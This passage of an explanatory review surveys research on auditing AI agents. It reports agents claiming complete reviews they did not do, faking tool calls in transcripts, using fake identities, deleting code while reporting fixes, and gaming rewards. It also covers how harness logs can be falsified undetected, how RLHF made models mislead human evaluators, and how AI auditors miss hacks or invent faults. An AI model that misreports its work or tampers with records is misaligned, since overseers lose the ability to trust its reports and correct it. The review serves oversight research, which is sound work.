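An agent can also mislead an auditor just by describing its work inaccurately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when nothing prevents the agent from doing the work. They gave agents five review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and examining code for a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release decision. Each task required the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Every model could read all of a task's files at once.

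Smyth and colleagues ran eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Anthropic's tool, with 20 runs per model and task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened. It applied a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Another AI model compared the agent's report with this list. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files so they could see what each review missed.

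| Result of the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs their reports were misleading, either because they claimed a complete review or because they didn't mention the missed files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. An auditor with only the reports would have trouble telling which reviews were complete. Even if every agent that touched all the files said so, 63% of the reports that mentioned no missed files would have come from incomplete reviews.

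Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are copies of the main model or other models working under it. Coverage improved, but when a review was still incomplete, its report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding reviews and are probably higher than the rates for agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models. The comparison also requires a complete log. If the software failed to log a file the agent had read, a truthful report would look like an overclaim.

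Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a false statement about the work done, whatever the reason for it. They offer two explanations, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries during training, since human feedback can favour persuasive work over correct work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing a job and saying it was finished. After its earlier model o3 made false claims, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

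Other cases are harder to explain without some aim to mislead. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of altering them, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had used fake identities to deal with the maintainer of a software project, who rejected the code.

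For the owner, an agent's intent mainly affects which evidence is still reliable. An agent that overstates its work out of habit leaves an accurate log, so anyone who compares its report with the log will notice a false claim such as "I reviewed all the files". An agent that means to deceive has reason to alter the log as well, which may make the same claim very hard to expose. Auditors cannot tell in advance which case they face, so it seems sensible to collect evidence as if the agent meant to deceive, without treating a false report as proof that it did.

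### Tying each claim to its evidence

One response to false accounts is to demand a receipt for every claim. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) defines a receipt as a trace from a statement to the specific evidence that supports it. A receipt shows the evidence for an answer but not why the model gave that answer. Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. When he added irrelevant files to the folder, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, and the models' stated confidence was not a reliable sign of which answers were wrong. He concludes that the burden of proof should shift from the model to the evidence, though he did not test whether receipts help.

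A receipt proves little if the agent also supplies the evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent submits each claim with the location of its source, and the verifier fetches the source itself. If the claim is an exact value, such as the savings goal in a household budget, a program compares it with the stored figure. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited passage, so the agent's explanation can't affect the verdict. In the worked example, an agent claims to have emailed a report, but the verifier finds nothing at the location the agent gave and rejects the claim.

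The receipt must also contain the evidence that the particular claim requires. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examines which kinds of evidence are enough to settle 12 claims from agent evaluations. Neither full transcripts nor ordinary signed receipts settled any of them, because each lacked a necessary input, the rules of the test, or evidence about the whole batch of runs. Receipts designed for the specific claims settled all 12. An auditor with a long, genuine transcript may therefore be unable to tell whether a reported average left out the bad runs.

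*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) goes further and doesn't let the agent decide whether to report the job as done. The system first turns a goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. It can report success only if every check on the path has run and passed. Deng tested it with three models on 70 programming tasks, five times each, and compared it with two other ways of running the same models. The system falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs, against 8.10% and 25.05% for the others.

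Deng proves that the system cannot falsely report success if a passed check is always right, the system never skips a check, and the checks together cover the whole goal. The last condition is the weak one because an AI model writes the checks. In an earlier trial, the task called for a file named hello.py, but the model wrote checks for hellopy.py. The agent passed them honestly, and the system reported that the task was done. The safeguard can also reduce the amount of work completed. In a pilot with four tasks, the system produced four correct programs but ran out of time before it could confirm two. The results come from a single independent author and concern tasks whose answers a program can check, but the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent being truthful.

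### Who writes the record

All of these schemes need a trustworthy record. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which ties each claim to the exact passage and tool call behind it, explicitly assumes that the logger and the software running the agent can be trusted. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Hearsay*. The harness, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf, usually also writes the log. In the sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

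People often suggest sealing the log with a hash chain, a series of linked codes that reveals any later change. Dai and colleagues added one to a harness and then made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

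Logs can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Such rejections, and similar ones, left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs, though the logs otherwise looked complete and orderly.

In tests by Dai and colleagues, checking logs against a second record exposed alterations much more reliably than careful reading did. When they altered one item in each of 115 logs, their best-calibrated model reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. They also kept a ledger outside the harness of the messages that passed to and from the model and the processes that ran. They compared the ledger with the log in both directions, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and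 anything found only in the log as an invention. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

That result deserves some caution because Dai and colleagues made the alterations themselves, and no agent was trying to tamper with the ledger. The comparison also covers only what passed through the two points they watched. A ledger can confirm that a model asked to run a test and received a pass, but not that the test was good or that the conditions were normal.

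### Making a forgery harder than the work

An auditor can apply the same principle at any point on the path of evidence by collecting the evidence through a route that the audited system cannot reach. The auditor in the stories could type in the bank's address from an old statement, or ask the bank to write to her directly. Better still, she could have the company transfer the money to another account, since a forged balance cannot be transferred. At the power plant, the owner could compare the meters with the grid operator's readings and the fuel supplier's books. These ordinary precautions prevent one false website from corrupting several checks at once.

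Some ways of forging evidence will remain possible, so it also matters how much a forger must give up to use them. Perez-Richet and Skreta study the best test for an approver who knows that the other side can secretly falsify its inputs. Suppose a power plant must be able to produce 100 megawatts to be approved, and plants range from 50 to 150. The owner gains one point from approval, whatever the plant's true output, and can make the plant appear more powerful in the test, losing 0.05 points for each extra megawatt.

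If the pass mark is 100 megawatts, the operator of a plant that produces 90 loses half a point by exaggerating its output and gains a whole point by passing, so operators of plants between 80 and 100 have a reason to cheat. If the pass mark is 120, the operator of a plant that produces 95 would have to overstate its output by 25 megawatts and lose 1.25 points, so he doesn't try. The operator of a plant that produces 110 loses only half a point and does exaggerate. At exactly 100, the operator breaks even. Every adequate plant can therefore pass, and no operator of an inadequate plant gains by cheating. The approver sets the mark above the output he wants because he expects operators of good plants to exaggerate, and operators of bad plants would lose more by exaggerating enough to pass than they would gain.

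In the general result, everyone at or above the stricter standard *ŝ* is approved with the same probability *p*. An applicant with a true value *s* below it, who tests honestly, is approved with probability

max{0, *p* − *γc*(*ŝ*|*s*)}

where *γc*(*ŝ*|*s*) is the cost of passing off *s* as *ŝ*. Where this is above zero, it is exactly what the applicant would gain on balance by cheating, which removes the incentive. Perez-Richet and Skreta then have adequate applicants cheat and inadequate ones test honestly, since neither loses by it and the approver benefits.

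The less a plant loses by cheating, the more the approver must give up to prevent it. Suppose a plant loses only 0.0125 points for each megawatt it falsely adds to its reading. A plant that produces 90 megawatts could then reach even a pass mark of 150 by giving up 0.75 points. To stop it from cheating its way to certain approval, the test must give it a 25% chance of approval on its honest reading. If plants lose even less by cheating, the test must also turn away some good ones. If they lose nothing, the test gives the approver no useful information unless she can detect the falsification itself. If she can detect it, she can trust a result less the more falsification she sees, and the best tests then need more grades than pass and fail.

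This result is troubling for audits that depend on an agent's own account, because an agent can write a false sentence with almost no effort. A stricter standard for written reports would only make the reports more impressive. The result also suggests that an outside ledger is most useful where records are easiest to forge.

Using the stricter standard to train AI creates a further problem. Perez-Richet and Skreta's approver doesn't mind if good applicants cheat, as long as the right ones pass. A developer should mind, because training would reward a system for falsifying evidence whenever its work was adequate but below the mark, and so could teach it the habit that the audit is meant to prevent. Smyth and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly.

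An AI in training also pays no money for a forgery, so something else has to deter it, most naturally the risk that the forgery will fail. Suppose again that honest work succeeds 60% of the time and that a system can forge any one record with probability 0.9. If the owner checks three records that the system must forge separately, a forgery passes 73% of the time and still beats honest work. If the owner checks five, it passes 59% of the time, and honest work does slightly better even without a penalty. (If each check also wrongly rejects 1% of real successes, the owner needs six.) A single break-in that reaches all the records would remove this protection, so who keeps the records matters more than how many there are.

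Staging a physical outcome can become as expensive as producing it. If inspectors may arrive at any hour, a system that is faking a supply of electricity must keep the generator running all day to be sure of passing, so it actually produces the electricity.

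## Human auditors who approve convincing but wrong work

An inspector can have accurate records and still approve work that failed. Suppose an AI system runs a power plant badly for a month. The shortfall can be found in the logs, but only by adding up two columns forty pages apart, and the system's summary attributes the low figures to planned maintenance. The inspector has an hour and has never run a turbine. The summary is clear and plausible, so she approves the work. If the developer then trains the system on her approval, training will reward whatever made the summary plausible, whether or not the plant improves.

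### Time, expertise and the system's own explanation

Checking a piece of work can take nearly as much effort as doing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an opinion paper on AI agents in science, explains that a person checking a script or a derivation has to work out what it should do, compare each step against that, and decide which deviations matter. People are tempted to skim when a deadline is close. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), an interview study of people who used AI at hackathons (short contests to build software), those who preferred to review the AI's work in small pieces stopped doing so when time ran short. In fields they did not know well, they could not reliably judge the work.

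People tend to check the system's account of the work instead of the work itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent that listed its steps as it went. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the cart held only two.

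A later study, also of twelve people, tested a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

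*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The probability *d* that an inspector detects a fault may therefore fall simply because the system fails less often.

Some of these mistakes end up in the data that developers treat as ground truth. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a second review of 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled successful, in which 8 (27%) were failures under the paper's own guidelines. The annotators' probability of detecting a failure can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many failures they rejected. Some of the 8 may also reflect stricter guidelines rather than annotator mistakes.

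### Training a model on what people approve

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the first model for outputs the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch.

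Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the evaluator had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers to the questions from readers who had worked without a time limit, and they knew which programs were correct from an average of 34 tests per program.

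The evaluators were 35 native English speakers experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, then dropped those who agreed blindly, cheated or were careless. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Both versions of the model answered the same 250 questions per task.

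Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with either a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments, or a general one, which imitated users' preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They used two tests because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

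| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more correct. The last two columns cover only the questions that both versions got wrong. Subtracting their values from 1 gives the detection probability, which fell from 0.59 to 0.35, from 0.53 to 0.30, and from 0.70 to 0.52.

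An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. If half of the answers were correct, the error rate equals (1 − *J*)/2, where the sign of *J* = *d* − *f* determines whether training on the verdicts favours correct or wrong answers. *J* would then have fallen from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward, so training on these evaluators' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers. With the general reward, *J* would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.04.

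The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's invented statistics and quotations were more convincing, and its arguments no longer drifted from one answer to the other. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

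Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing.

### Whether the reward or the method was at fault

To find the cause, Wen and colleagues trained further versions of both models, rewarding the question-answering model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Evaluators judged these versions on 160 of the 250 questions. The models' outputs were correct more often, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's tendency to approve wrong outputs grew far less than it had with the flawed rewards. Models therefore become misleading because they are trained with rewards that a wrong output can also earn, not because of reinforcement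 learning itself.

The programming comparison supports this better than the question-answering one because it changed only the number of tests. In question answering, the accurate reward also left the argument unscored, so the model never learned to argue well. Evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which Wen and colleagues counted as not approving. A model rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accurate answers might have misled people more.

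A more serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model received it. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues retrained the model with this code, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

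They then repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, full passages for both models, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They had too little computing power to test the task-specific reward, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. The code cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions, and they did not test how much that mattered. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack full information too.

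This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. It affects the figures in the table less, because they record what careful people concluded about the outputs they saw. It also makes the mechanism easier to understand. If a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognise one, training can only make the model more persuasive. Truncated passages created that situation by accident, but a task too hard for both the model and its auditor would also create it.

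The models in the experiment are also old and small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Newer models are right more often, which reduces the pressure to bluff on tasks like these, but their mistakes are probably better written. Some later evidence suggests that responses can still win more approval while becoming less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

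### Checking an answer one has already seen

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators only minutes, while Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave some of theirs much longer. Their paper, *Confirmation bias*, is about how auditors are affected by knowing the system's answer before they begin. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes.

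In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer to each question and how confident they were in it. Half of them then read two AI-written arguments, one for each option. After that, everyone questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and then revised their answers. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

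In the second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. A separate group of ten never saw the model's answer.

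| What people had before their final answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 69% |
| Arguments for both options, then conversation | 73% |
| The model's answer, then research | 74% |
| The model's answer and suggested questions, then research | 73% |
| Research alone (10 people) | 73% |

The model alone was right 75% of the time in both studies, so anyone who had copied its answers would have matched or beaten every average in the table. Reading both arguments did not significantly raise accuracy overall. It helped on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The suggested research questions lowered accuracy from 74% to 72% among the first 67 freelancers. Specialists later judged that only about 40% of those suggestions were likely to help. Among the remaining 39 freelancers, who also earned $15 for each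 correct answer, the suggestions made no clear difference.

In the second study, people who researched a wrong answer became more confident that it was right, even with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people confirmed one of the answer's supporting claims, they trusted its conclusion more. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, so an inspector who verifies nine of them can come away reassured about the tenth. (People did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research was not worthless.)

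The first study also allows a rough estimate of how well these people would do as auditors. The model's initial answer was wrong on 192 questions, and people reached the right answer on 72 of them, so *d* was about 0.38. This is slightly too high, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. The overall accuracy implies that people rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

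### Persuading a voter and deceiving an inspector

Current models are far more persuasive than those in either experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers were at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In text conversations about British policy, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

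The shifts in opinion in these experiments cannot be converted into a fall in *d* for an inspector. Participants were judging policies, which have no agreed right answer, so those who changed their minds after hearing new arguments may have been right to do so. They also had no records to consult and earned nothing for spotting a falsehood. An inspector checks questions of fact, such as whether a generator ran on Tuesday, and can look for evidence outside the conversation.

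The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An inspector who relies on her impression of the system's honesty may be no better at noticing false claims. The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would be little help to an inspector who files her report the same day.

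The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. An owner might therefore try limiting the length of the explanations the system gives its auditors, though the experiments didn't test whether this helps anyone judge facts.

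### More time, blind review and specialists

More time helps in some cases. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from people with no time limit, so people could settle those questions by reading the whole passage. But Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent 20 minutes on research and grew more confident in wrong answers. The difference may be in how people use the time, since reading the original evidence is likely to help more than looking for support for an explanation they already half believe.

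Blind review can hide who did the work or what they concluded. Wen and colleagues hid who did the work, and evaluators' error rates still rose. This is unsurprising, since the evaluators could still see the misleading argument. Hiding the system's conclusion is more promising, although the ten people who worked without it averaged only 73%.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an auditor. If a system answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, an auditor who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time, but she catches none of its errors. Suppose another auditor works alone, is right 73% of the time and makes her mistakes independently of the system's. She will disagree with about 18 of its 25 wrong answers (*d* = 0.73) and about 20 of its 75 right ones (*f* = 0.27). With so many false alarms, her disagreement is only a reason to look more closely. Independence is also an optimistic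 assumption, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people. The ten people also varied widely. Two scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the model's answers, and two scored below 60%.

Asking auditors to judge before they read the explanation is a milder version of the same remedy. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' two main experiments gave a first estimate, but this did not protect them. In the first study, the average probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. No comparison group skipped the first estimate, so it may have helped a little. But the first guesses were right only 55% of the time, so people had little reason to stick to them. A stricter procedure would have the auditor finish her own investigation and record a verdict before she opens the system's account. Neither study tried this. An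 audit would then cost about as much as the work itself, which an owner can probably afford only because audits cover a small sample.

Specialists have more knowledge to check a plausible explanation against, and domain experts did verify the answers to Recchia and colleagues' questions. But experts can still be fooled. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced Python programmers, though not professionals, and they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

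A specialist's advantage may also shrink. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people helped by a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the assisted group's success came from answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. An owner can test whether a particular specialist still does by giving her work with planted faults and counting how many she finds.

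## AI auditors that overlook evidence or invent findings

Developers increasingly use AI models as auditors because a model doesn't get tired and can read in minutes a set of logs that would take a human inspector days. Like human auditors, these models can approve failed work and reject good work. They can also report faults that do not exist.

### From a report to a verdict

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) describes a small repair job that an AI auditor might check. An error message in a login program could reveal users' access tokens, and an agent had to pass the message through an existing function that removes them. Only 18 of 44 attempts succeeded. In some of the worst failures, the agent deleted core login functions from the file and then reported that it had fixed the leak. An auditor checking one of those attempts could make a mistake at any step.

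| Step | What the auditor does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the case | Reads the task, the agent's report and perhaps a log | The damaged file is not in the package |
| Choose what to check | Lists the claims that matter | Checks that the leak is gone, but not that login still works |
| Gather evidence | Opens the file and runs the tests | Opens an old copy |
| Compare | Sets each claim against the evidence | Takes a test that never ran for a pass |
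| Decide | Combines the findings into a verdict | Treats the missing functions as a minor defect |

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists similar errors and adds two more. Several models that discuss a case may agree on the wrong answer, and a model that keeps notes may carry a mistake from one case into the next.

Developers can make some of these steps easier. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, gives its AI auditors the agent's final code, its written results, a record of the files it read and wrote, and independently recomputed scores. With the recomputed scores, the auditors don't have to rely on the scores the agent reported. They first decide whether the agent's improvement was genuine, and classify the type of cheating only if it was not.

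The comparison step can work very well when the auditor has the right files. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model review the work of a research agent that cited a textbook chapter on causal inference. The reviewer found that the saved copy of the chapter was byte-for-byte identical to the home page of a school of public health, so the agent had never retrieved the chapter. But the researchers also found that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task.

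### Evidence that never reaches the auditor

Many AI judges see only the work and any material sent with it. You et al. identify two kinds of evidence that such a judge may lack. One is the state of the world outside the text, such as what a file now contains or whether a program runs. The other is outside knowledge, such as whether a recommended dose matches current prescribing information. A judge without that knowledge may also reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar.

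An auditor with a log of the agent's actions can still miss hacks and flag honest runs. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a model on runs from 26 tasks, giving it the task, the log and the original result. The model missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its detection probability *d* was therefore 0.35 and its false alarm rate *f* was 0.625. Since *d* − *f* is about −0.28, training on these verdicts would have favoured the hacks. The log shows what an agent tried, but the auditor also needs the grader's code to know which attempts could affect the score, and a record of the outcome to know which ones did. For example, an agent that edits a test file gains nothing if the grader uses its own copy.

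Lv and colleagues measured how much additional evidence helps AI auditors. Their benchmark has 281 tasks based on employees' real sessions with OpenClaw, software through which an AI agent edits files and runs commands. People classified the results as done, partly done, failed, unclear, or no output. One AI auditor judged each case from the task, the marking criteria and the agent's final output. A second auditor also had summaries of the agent's tool use, data about the run, and the results of a program written to check that task.

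Raw agreement with people can be misleading, because two judges who assign verdicts at random will still sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

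| Comparison with human verdicts | Final output only | With execution evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Kappa | 0.128 | 0.748 |
| Wrongly called done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Done, but not recognised as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |
| Violations missed | 29.7% | 11.4% |

Based on the kappas, chance alone would have produced about 22% agreement for the first auditor and 27% for the second. The first auditor's actual agreement was therefore about an eighth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the second's was about three quarters of the way.

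The auditor without evidence was wrong mostly because it failed to recognise finished work, so the extra evidence helped mostly by reducing false alarms. If the error rates are shares of the unfinished and the finished tasks respectively, *f* fell from 0.65 to 0.12 with the extra evidence, while *d* rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

Part of this improvement came from giving the auditor the checking program's results, which were the answers or something close to them. An auditor that had to devise its own checks would probably gain less. The evidence was also genuine, as far as anyone knows. If an agent forged its logs, giving the auditor more of them could make the agent's false claims more persuasive.

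The ability to look for evidence does not guarantee better verdicts either. You et al. compared judges that use tools or several models with judges that only reason about the text, and found no consistent advantage for either group. On JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct one of two answers, the best score was 66.7% for judges with tools or several models and 67.7% for judges that only reason. But benchmarks like this supply two finished answers and leave a judge little to investigate, so their results are weaker evidence about audits of agents' work.

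### Evidence that the auditor misjudges

An auditor may have the decisive evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 cases for each model it tested. When models identified a hack, they usually quoted the offending code, such as an expected answer written directly into the program. When they missed one, they had often relied too much on the audited agent's own account. They also tended to label sham solutions as poor engineering rather than hacks, even after receiving more specific instructions.

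Research papers are harder to audit, because a false claim may contain a real number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that nine AI agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open scientific problems. They traced 211 reported results by hand and found that the agents' files supported 158 of them. Another 47 numbers were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 had no source there. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as the time a step had taken, in seconds.

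An auditor who only searches the files for a reported number will approve an unsupported result if the number appears there. Even when Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the surrounding passage and the three best-matching entries from the files, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported results.

They also wrote a checking program that uses no AI. For each matching entry, it calculates a score from the words they share:

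score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

*C* is the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words that label the entry in the files. The program then repeats the calculation for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the number with the last digits slightly changed. It certifies the result only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the files contained 0.87487 under a label that named the same quantity, and no decoy scored as high.

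The program accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported results, but it did not certify 80 of the 158 supported ones. If the owner treated every uncertified result as false, the program would have *d* = 0.87 and *f* = 0.51, while Opus 5.5 had *d* = 0.64 and *f* of about 0.05. The difference *d* − *f* would be 0.36 for the program and 0.59 for Opus 5.5, so the program would provide a weaker training signal even though it is stricter.

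Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead recommend accepting what the program certifies and sending the remaining cases to people, with an AI model helping to sort those cases. This suggests adding a third verdict in training, "not settled", that carries no penalty. But a system could exploit that verdict by keeping poor records, so someone would still have to investigate some of the unsettled cases.

### Faults that were never there

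In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase in each of 150 academic papers. In one paper "robust" became "fragile", and in many "supply chain" became "dolphin choir". They then asked the free version of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find these errors in 60 of the papers.

| Papers given at once | Planted errors | Errors found |
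|---|---|---|
| 1 (two trials) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 7 and 3 (one batch of each) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 (six batches) | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the batches of eight, the model reported errors that appeared in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons for them, in the table format the researchers had requested. Parekh and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

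Batch size alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. In the batch of seven, the model found 15 of 21 errors (71%), and one more paper should not reduce that to almost nothing. The researchers had supplied links instead of the text, so the model may have failed to open the papers in the later batches. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from overload. They also tested only one model, with one scored run for each condition, so the collapse may not recur with other models or in repeated runs. Whatever the cause, the model's output never stated that it had been unable to do the job.

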